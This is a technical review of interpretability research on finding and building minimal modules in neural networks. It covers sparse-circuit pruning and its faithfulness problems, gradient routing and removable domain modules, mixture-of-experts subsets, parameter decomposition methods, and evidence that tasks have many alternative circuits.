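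They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python text equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits passed tests of necessity as well as sufficiency. Reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

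### Two circuits read by hand

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark, copies the mark's type from the second neuron's signal, and raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

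Such a head can focus sharply on one token. Attention multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key, and exponentiates the product. In a made-up example, the query is 2, and the key is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at the 50 other tokens in the context. The products are 10 and 0, so the quotation mark receives e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 50), or 99.8 percent, of the attention.

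This circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between the rest of the network and the two neurons and the head's two channels. Some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not, so even here the module's parts may serve other functions.

To close a list, the model has to write "]" after a flat list and "]]" after a list inside another list. In the circuit that Gao and colleagues found, an opening bracket token activates a detector, and an attention head in layer 2 averages the detector's activation over the whole context. A head in layer 4 then favors "]]" if this average exceeds a threshold.

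Averaging is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with 1 opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.10, and a nested list with 2 among 10 gives 0.20, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.10 and the model should wrongly write "]". A stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, since 2 brackets among 12 tokens give 0.17.

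Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the unpruned model, and both worked. This is much better evidence that the circuit reflects how the unpruned model works than a low task loss is, because the pruning did not reward the circuit for predicting that model's mistakes on unusual inputs. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues produced the description with 7 nodes and 4 edges partly by hand, removing components that seemed redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. The channels in the simplified circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without first choosing the task.

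### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to solve a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI), and to choose between a question mark and a period. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on the first two tasks, but the advantage was weaker on the third. The circuits also looked understandable, but closer examination showed that they could still misrepresent the full model.

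The meaningless rule discussed earlier, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, comes from this replication. Pruning found a circuit for the rule with about 30 nodes and more than 95 percent accuracy, while the ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Training on stories should not produce a circuit for that rule, so the mask must have assembled it, much as masks can make untrained networks recognize digits.

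Even on the real tasks, some circuits worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, this head had lost the nodes that direct its attention, so it weighted every token equally. It still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Some nodes also changed roles. One tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the last token did not depend on that name.

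In the IOI task, a prompt like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him", to match the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. That shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender. On such prompts the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these prompts. The runs differed only in their random starting masks and the order of the examples.

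The rescaling step that transformers apply to the residual stream may be partly responsible. Pruning leaves smaller vectors in the stream, and rescaling magnifies them, so a few nodes can have the effect that many had before. Holding the scale at the full model's value made circuits much larger. The change helped a larger model's circuits generalize to names of the same gender, but made a smaller model's circuits worse.

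It is uncertain how far these findings count against the OpenAI circuits. The replication mostly replaced removed nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages did. The researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The researcher concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that sparse training is a mistake. The replication leaves open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a pruning method that required faithfulness.

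Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. In principle, a node outside the circuit should be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary text, but they found this much harder than replacing it with its average. They think using the average is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. The replication gives reason to doubt that, at least when nodes are replaced with zeros. The objection is weaker for the bracket circuit because the full model made the errors predicted from the circuit.

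In a reply to the replication, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and suggested a cause. When a search can disable many nodes at once, it can choose a set whose effects cancel. If two discarded nodes add 5 and −5 to the right answer's score, disabling both changes nothing, although each matters in the full model. The researcher recommended disabling only some of the discarded nodes at a time, chosen at random or by an adversarial search for the most harmful combination. Random choice would disable just one of the pair half the time, which would expose the problem.

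Another reader objected that being able to find a usable screw by searching through enough scrap metal doesn't prove that a screw's shape tells us nothing about its purpose. This is a fair defense of studying trained parts, but it doesn't help someone who has only the result of the search and wants to know whether the screw came from the machine or the scrap heap.

One later study avoids the problem by not searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero in the full model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". They tested each rule by disabling the weight everywhere except where the rule held, and computed

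recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_none − L_full).

Here L_full is the intact model's loss, L_none is the loss with the weight disabled everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight active only where the rule holds. A weight passed if recovery was at least 0.75, if keeping the weight active only where the rule did not hold recovered at most 0.25, and if the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

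On fresh text, 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model passed the test reliably, compared with 9.6 percent in a sparse model from the replication, 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same design as that sparse model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The percentages depended heavily on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models did not. Sparse training therefore seems to give more weights a consistent use in the full network. But most nonzero weights failed the test, and the rules don't show what a weight computes, only when it matters.

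### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. Gao and colleagues also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they don't expect such models to ever match the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore proposes either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability.

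Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of small translators, one that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that converts them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions.

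They then changed one node in the sparse model and used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model. In a prompt with a double quote, they set the node for quote type to the value it has after a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change made the dense model more likely to treat "return True" as "while True", but the effect was weaker.

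These two results show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the right behavior, but not that the dense model computes its answer through the same steps as the sparse circuit. A dense model could store the type of quotation mark similarly but find and use it differently.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model by approximating a dense weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that each unit between A and B has few connections. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits usually needed fewer connections than those from other methods when the replacements were of equal quality. Most tests replaced only one matrix, but one on GPT-2 small replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices.

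### Choosing in advance where a capability goes

Sparse training makes circuits smaller but leaves the network to decide where they form. Gradient routing lets the developer decide. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it as a change to the backward pass of training, in which the network works out how to adjust each weight. For an activation a and a mask value m, they compute

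m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum is always a, so the network's output doesn't change. But when m is 0, the current example can't change any weights through that activation. With different masks for different kinds of text, each part of the network learns from its own kind.

In an early demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for all the other digits.

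Training on a few labelled examples can also draw related material into the same part of the network. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's residual stream, but that dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los". They call this absorption, and argue that once a part of the network is useful for a topic, it also helps with unlabelled text on that topic, which leaves less for the other parts to learn.

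Cloud and colleagues' largest test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words connected with virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the initial damage was not specific to virology. They then trained the model briefly on general text, and afterwards on two virology examples to test whether the ability would return. The remaining increase was 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on general text, so the separation appeared only after retraining.

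Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for the knowledge to be removed. The training treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the target topic updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as unrelated runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
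- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text on the target topic leaks into weights not reserved for that topic. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, and left 20 percent of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. With the reserved weights removed, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7 percent. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

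Shilov and colleagues also used SGTM to train a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, then removed its knowledge of biology. Bringing the model's loss on biology back to that of an ordinary model took 350 steps of further training, the same as for a model whose training text had excluded biology and related subjects. Recovery took only 50 steps when a standard unlearning method was applied after training. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 percent. They measured only loss, and their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

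### One removable module for each domain

The next version of the idea gives a model several removable modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each layer has a large core MLP, E₁, and a smaller one for each special domain. Its output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Text from a special domain always updates that domain's module, but updates the core only some of the time. During some of the training on general text, a random module is switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it.

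Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with training a separate model on filtered text for each combination of domains. They converted each loss into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. On children's stories with four special topics, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics whose module was on, compared with 0.96 for filtering. When only the aliens module was on, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

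A ratio of 0.61 is far from what total ignorance would produce. A model never trained on stories about deadlines can still predict one fairly well from what it learned about English and other stories. Removing a module can make a model resemble one that was never trained on certain text, but it can't remove the model's ability to predict that text from what it learned elsewhere.

GRAM also separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in an 800-million-parameter model. Each module had 49.2 million parameters. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the gap between removed and retained abilities widened as the models grew. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

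### Experts that can work without the others

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models have separable parts, but their experts don't divide neatly by domain. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that the experts in a standard model tended to specialize in surface features such as prepositions or proper names. A mathematics problem contains many of these features, so it needs many experts.

During training, EMO restricts each document to a pool of experts, which the router selects by averaging its scores over the whole document. The router then picks each token's eight experts from that pool. Because a document usually stays on one subject, experts that share a pool tend to learn related subjects, with no need for domain labels. EMO randomly varies the pool size from document to document so that groups of different sizes learn to work without the other experts.

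Wang and colleagues trained this model, EMO, and a standard one on a trillion tokens. Both had 14 billion parameters, with about 1 billion active for each token, and 128 experts per layer. With all their experts available, the two models performed similarly. EMO scored 42.8 percent on the MMLU exam and the standard model scored 42.4 percent, but EMO was slightly worse on most other tests.

They then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject. When both models kept a quarter of their experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. A 15-point loss on MMLU would leave the standard model close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. For EMO, a few example questions were enough to choose the experts, and a simple ranking worked about as well as EASY-EP.

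These tests show that a small group of experts is enough for its subject, but not that the group is poor at other subjects or that the full model would lose its ability in that subject without the group. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups of experts to control what a model can do, but leave this to future work.

### Finding a module compared with building one in

The methods differ in who chooses the module's parts and in what the experiments establish about them.

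| Method | How the parts are chosen | Largest scale | With only the module's parts active | With the module removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | By a search after training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Reaches the target loss on its task | Performs badly on its task |
| SGTM | By the developer before training | 254 million parameters | Not designed to run alone | Relearns biology slowly |
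| GRAM | By the developer before training | 5 billion parameters | Not designed to run alone | Resembles a model trained on filtered text |
| EMO | By routing during training and a ranking afterwards | 14 billion parameters | Loses about 1 point with a quarter of the experts | Left to future work |

The main objection to circuits found by pruning is that the mask itself may supply the ability. This objection does not apply to SGTM's reserved neurons, because the developer chooses them before training. If removing them specifically impairs the network's performance on biology, training must have put some knowledge of biology there.

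Results from a network trained this way apply only to that network. SGTM shows that a network can keep biology knowledge in 64 neurons per layer and one head, with the help of all its other weights, but not where an ordinary model keeps it. The same limitation applies to sparse models, which is why the bridges matter. The developer also has to know before training which capabilities will need separating, except with EMO, where the domains emerge from the documents.

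Separating capabilities in a finished model is harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that unlearning is fragile partly because ordinary models are not organized in a way that lets one capability be removed cleanly. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after the original training. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4 percent on a test of that knowledge after those experts were removed, because masking had kept new knowledge out of the original experts but had not erased what they already contained. Adding pressure to forget and a new routing rule moved much more of the knowledge, but some remained until a further cleanup step.

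Making a finished network sparse may not separate its capabilities either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular but not its computation. Wang and colleagues had slightly more success applying EMO's routing rule late in a standard model's training. The model showed signs of modularity, but training with the rule from the start worked best.

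## Splitting the weights into components instead of selecting units

Most searches of a trained network choose among units that the architecture supplies, such as heads, neurons or single weights. But a capability could occupy a compact part of the network that matches no set of these units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that knows the sky is blue. The network might store this fact using neurons scattered over several layers, and with superposition those neurons would also be used for other things, so no set of neurons would contain only this fact. But if we list all the network's weights as one long vector, the fact could still correspond to a single direction, and removing that direction would remove the fact.

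A made-up matrix with four weights shows how this can happen. With a semicolon between rows,

[2 0; 0 2] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1].

The best way to split the matrix on the left depends on which inputs occur in practice, so it can't be determined from the weights alone. Suppose the inputs are all multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The first term on the right then produces the whole output for one kind of input, and the second produces it for the other, although each term involves both neurons. Splitting the matrix by neuron, as its form suggests, would require both parts on every input. If the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1) instead, the split by neuron would be better. Parameter decomposition therefore uses data to look for a sum in which each input needs few of the terms.

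Braun and colleagues developed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It uses gradients to estimate how much each term influences the output on a given input, then trains the highest-scoring terms to reproduce that output alone. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call it impractical because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. Their replacement uses smaller terms, learns to predict which ones are needed for each input, and checks the predictions with random ablations. They tested it on slightly larger models, and it recovered known mechanisms more accurately than APD.

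### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a complete, though small, language model. Their method, developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix, called a subcomponent. It measures how far an input x points along v_c and adds that multiple of u_c to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents do not reproduce.

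A second network predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token position. A value of 1 means the model needs the whole subcomponent there, while 0 means removing any fraction of it should leave the output unchanged. Going by its published dimensions, the second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it analyses.

VPD tests the predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask value

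m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on whatever r is. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the subcomponent can be off, on or anywhere in between. In stochastic ablation, r is random. In adversarial ablation, an optimizer adjusts the values of r to push the masked model's predictions as far as possible from the original's. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to lower five losses.

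| Loss | What it penalizes | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model when an adversary sets r | Even the worst ablation of unneeded subcomponents leaves the output intact |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence when r is random | Typical ablations leave the output intact |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions | Each position needs few subcomponents |
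| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many positions need | Each subcomponent does one simple job |
| Size of Δ | The squared entries of Δ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes small importance values increasingly costly.

The frequency loss discourages a single rank-one matrix from performing two unrelated functions, for example one when x points along v_c and another when x points the opposite way. For a subcomponent that is fully needed at s positions, this loss is s·log₂(1 + s). It is 25.4 for one subcomponent needed at 8 positions, but totals 18.6 for two subcomponents needed at 4 positions each. The importance loss is 8 in both cases, so only the frequency loss favors separating the functions.

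### Why every partial ablation has to work

Partial ablation guards against the cancellation described earlier, in which a search discards two important parts because their effects offset each other. Suppose subcomponent A raises the right answer's score by 3 and B lowers it by 3. If VPD gave both an importance of 0, random masks of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B would shift the score by 2.1, and adversarially chosen masks of 1 and 0 would shift it by 3. VPD can avoid the penalty for these shifts only by treating both subcomponents as important.

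Partial ablation also rules out a more extreme kind of false decomposition, in which each training text has its own subcomponent that reproduces the model's output on that text and is marked as unneeded on all others. With only the needed subcomponents on, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Partial ablation leaves the subcomponents for other texts partly on, and they distort the output.

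The importance network could also pass answers to the language model through its choice of subcomponents. Its input is the whole text, including tokens the language model has yet to predict, and choosing 205 of 10,000 subcomponents, roughly the numbers in the main experiment, can encode about 1,400 bits at each token position. Bushnaq and colleagues report that near-perfect reconstruction is trivial if training rewards accurate output when the importance values themselves are used as masks, so they leave that reward out.

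If the requirement holds, researchers can combine explanations. The subcomponents needed for one input and those needed for another together form a set that works on both. This is close to the monotonic property that Hadad and colleagues use, in which adding components to a set that passes a test never makes that set fail.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

The language model has four layers with six attention heads each. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million of the 67 million parameters, and left out the embeddings. After training, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The average token position needed 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1 percent.

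Some of these subcomponents span several attention heads. Two in the second layer, one query and one key, are important at nearly every position and together direct attention to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference. A search that could only keep or remove whole heads could not have isolated this behaviour.

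Bushnaq and colleagues measured reconstruction by finding the point in the original model's training when its loss matched the masked model's. The table gives that point as a percentage of the original model's training compute.

| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus a random fraction of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
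| Every subcomponent with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Every subcomponent with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Loss falls slowly late in training, so these percentages make small differences look large. A loss of 3.02 means the model gives the correct next token, on geometric average, about 27 percent less probability than the original does. With random masks, the figure is 12 percent. Random masks probably do better because they leave the supposedly unneeded subcomponents about half on, which suggests that those subcomponents still contribute.

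The decomposition did much worse under strong adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score below 11, so some ablations of "unneeded" subcomponents make the model far worse than random guessing. The search had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch, so the result doesn't just reflect a peculiarity of one text.

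### Six parts or 150

A prompt usually activates hundreds of subcomponents, most of them irrelevant to any one prediction. To isolate a behaviour, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and searched for new importance values that preserved one answer at one position. In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They pruned for this answer twice, once with random and adversarial ablations during the search and once with everything outside the chosen set switched off.

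| Probability of "her" | Pruned with an adversary (150 subcomponents) | Pruned without one (6 subcomponents) |
|---|---|---|
| Other subcomponents off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Other subcomponents on at random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversary controls the others | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two readable pathways. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and favor a pronoun. The six also produce "her" after "The lady lost". Ablating one of them, in the last attention layer, changes the full model's top prediction to "his", so the full model relies on at least that subcomponent.

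But the six components leave out much of what the model does. None of them belongs to a query or key matrix, so with all other components off, attention should be spread equally over the earlier tokens. One of the pruned story models had the same fault. The six also don't suppress the pathways that favor other words, which is why an adversary can defeat them easily. Even the set of 150 components is incomplete, since the adversary can still lower the probability of its answer below the full model's.

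The second case was closing a bracket. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning kept 158 subcomponents with an adversary and 14 without one. Ablating either of two MLP subcomponents from the full model reduced the probability to 0.158 or 0.243, and ablating both reduced it to 0.046. The model then favored other closing marks, so it still represented that something was open but not which kind of bracket.

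The bracket case also shows that a necessity test can mislead when researchers run it on an isolated module, because the module may not need a step that the full model needs. Ablating the second layer's attention output subcomponents at the last position lowered the full model's probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing the same subcomponents from the set of 158, with everything outside that set turned off, left the probability at about 1.000.

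In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say such results cast some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find, because those methods don't use an adversary. Two behaviours in one small model are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The doubt also applies only to whether a subnetwork explains its parent model, not to whether it can do the task by itself.

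### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent serves only one function, changing it should affect that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. When they replaced the write vector of one of the six with a direction that raises the score of "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

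Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with low-rank adapters trained to make the same change. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the edit did but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both measures. The researchers say they chose the task because it suited the method, so the result shows that some subcomponents are specific enough to edit, not that hand editing is generally better.

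In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning improved when restricted to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

### What a minimal module would still need

Subcomponents have clear advantages as building blocks for a minimal module. Together they reproduce the parent's weights almost exactly, they can span multiple heads or neurons, and ablating them doesn't require a replacement activation. They also take little storage. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while each of its subcomponents is two vectors with 1,536 numbers in total. The six subcomponents for "her" take up 18,432 numbers, not counting the embeddings.

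However, those six were chosen for one answer to one prompt. In the main decomposition, the needed subcomponents change from token to token, and a network much larger than the language model selects them. A module for a whole task would need either a fixed set of subcomponents that works on all the task's inputs or a much smaller network to select them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on only part of its data, which might provide a fixed set, but leave this to future work.

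It is also uncertain whether VPD works in large models. The announcement calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, got much less encouraging results applying VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a language model judge four texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. For VPD, the judge was right 37 percent of the time in GPT-2 small, 20 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent in Qwen-3-8B. For their own method, ASPD, it was right 68, 62 and 57 percent of the time.

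ASPD learns features of the activations and uses each one to switch a rank-one matrix on or off. It trains these matrices to reproduce the output of the original weight matrix rather than the whole model's predictions. In Qwen, removing the matrices most closely tied to a chosen feature changed that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

But ASPD leaves out the partial ablations and the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights, because Cao, Pruinelli and Thai found that these losses had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Their tests show that VPD's success in a four-layer model may not carry over to larger models, at least without more tuning, but not whether ASPD's parts would survive the ablations that exposed the six-part pronoun module.

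Another unsolved problem is how to group subcomponents into mechanisms. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, while even a simple behaviour can involve several matrices in different layers. VPD's clustering method merges subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token positions, so it can miss a mechanism in which a query at one token matches a key at another. Circuits that are active on every token are also hard to separate, because their importance values never differ.

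In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared several ways of grouping subcomponents. In 20 small networks with known mechanisms, grouping by shared importance matched the correct groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an exact match. No one knows the correct groups in the 67-million-parameter model, so Mayner tested how the clusters affected its predictions. On one prompt that called for a closing parenthesis, the selected clusters alone recovered 99.4 percent of the log-probability that the parenthesis lost when everything was turned off. Ablating them lowered its log-probability by 18.26. These clusters did better than the alternatives on both tests, but ablating them also disrupted unrelated text more, so some of the damage was probably not specific to parentheses.

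Researchers also haven't agreed on how strong the adversary should be allowed to be. Demanding complete robustness would be too strict, because circuits in superposition interfere slightly even when they are inactive. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each shift a score by 0.1, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel when all the circuits are kept, and random masks would typically leave a total of about 0.3. An adversary could keep only the upward shifts and move the score by 5, but few people would conclude from this that the model was using all 100 circuits.

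Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that someone might realistically perform when studying or editing the model, but say they have no fully satisfying answer. The choice affects how large a module appears. The adversary that left 150 subcomponents for "her" took only four steps at a time, and a stronger one would probably have left more.

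## Whether a task has only one smallest module

Even repeating the same search can change which components it finds. Yet researchers often speak of "the IOI circuit", as though the model had one mechanism for indirect object identification. Chen and colleagues call this the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that a model performs a given task through a unique or nearly unique mechanism in a particular part of its graph. Some benchmarks depend on it because they score a search by how closely its result matches one known circuit. Others reward the smallest circuit that does the task, on the assumption that further compression will leave an essential core.

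The four-component example violates the assumption, since {A, B} and {C} are both minimal and share no components. It doesn't show whether trained networks also violate the assumption.

### Testing every subnetwork of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. The network was so small that they could run its possible subnetworks one by one, with everything else removed. They found 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each of these as a set of logic gates, with every neuron's activations matching the output of its gate. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per subnetwork.

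Méloux and colleagues didn't require the subnetworks to be minimal, so some of the 85 may contain others. But they report that preferring the sparsest ones still left more than one explanation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four, which suggests that training a network on more tasks leaves fewer alternative explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working subnetworks.

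### Two sheaves with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives in GPT-2 small, which is far too large for exhaustive testing. Their method, Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion, first runs DiscoGP to find one sheaf. It then repeats the search with an extra term in the loss:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R.

E is the set of all edges, R contains the edges already used, and σ(l_e) is the probability that the new sheaf keeps edge e. The penalty discourages reusing an edge but doesn't forbid it.

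On IOI, this produced two sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100 percent accuracy and only 96 edges in common. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, though it is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two uniform random draws of these sizes from about 32,500 edges would share. The table compares searches that used the penalty with searches that differed only in their random starting values.

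| | Random starts only | With the overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in a pair of sheaves | 897 and 971 | 1,158 and 1,289 |
| Edges the pair shares | 292 | 96 |
| Shared edges expected by chance | 27 | 46 |
| Edges in all of 20 sheaves | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one of 20 sheaves | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Average accuracy of the 20 sheaves | 99.95% | 99.59% |

Without the penalty, two searches shared about 11 times as many edges as expected by chance. DiscoGP therefore selects some edges much more often than others, though it can find a module without most of them. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, so even the 11 edges that remained common to all twenty under the penalty need an explanation other than chance.

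The sheaves also differ much more in their edges than in their nodes. The two in the right-hand column contain 68 and 73 percent of the nodes, and their node overlap (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either) is 64 percent, compared with about 54 percent by chance. The sheaves mostly connect the same heads and MLP layers in different ways, so someone who wanted to delete whole components from GPT-2 small would have much less choice than someone deleting individual edges.

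The penalty also gave pairs with only 5 to 11 percent edge overlap on grammar tasks and on completing code documentation. In Pythia-160M, 20 penalized IOI sheaves had 39 edges in common, but they averaged only 80 percent accuracy.

Other search methods are unstable too. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run.

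### A sheaf with three edges

The 11 edges common to all 20 sheaves still had over 90 percent accuracy on IOI prompts when run alone. Chen and colleagues searched within them for the most compact sheaf and found one with three edges and 86.7 percent accuracy. These three edges form a single chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and from that head to the output.

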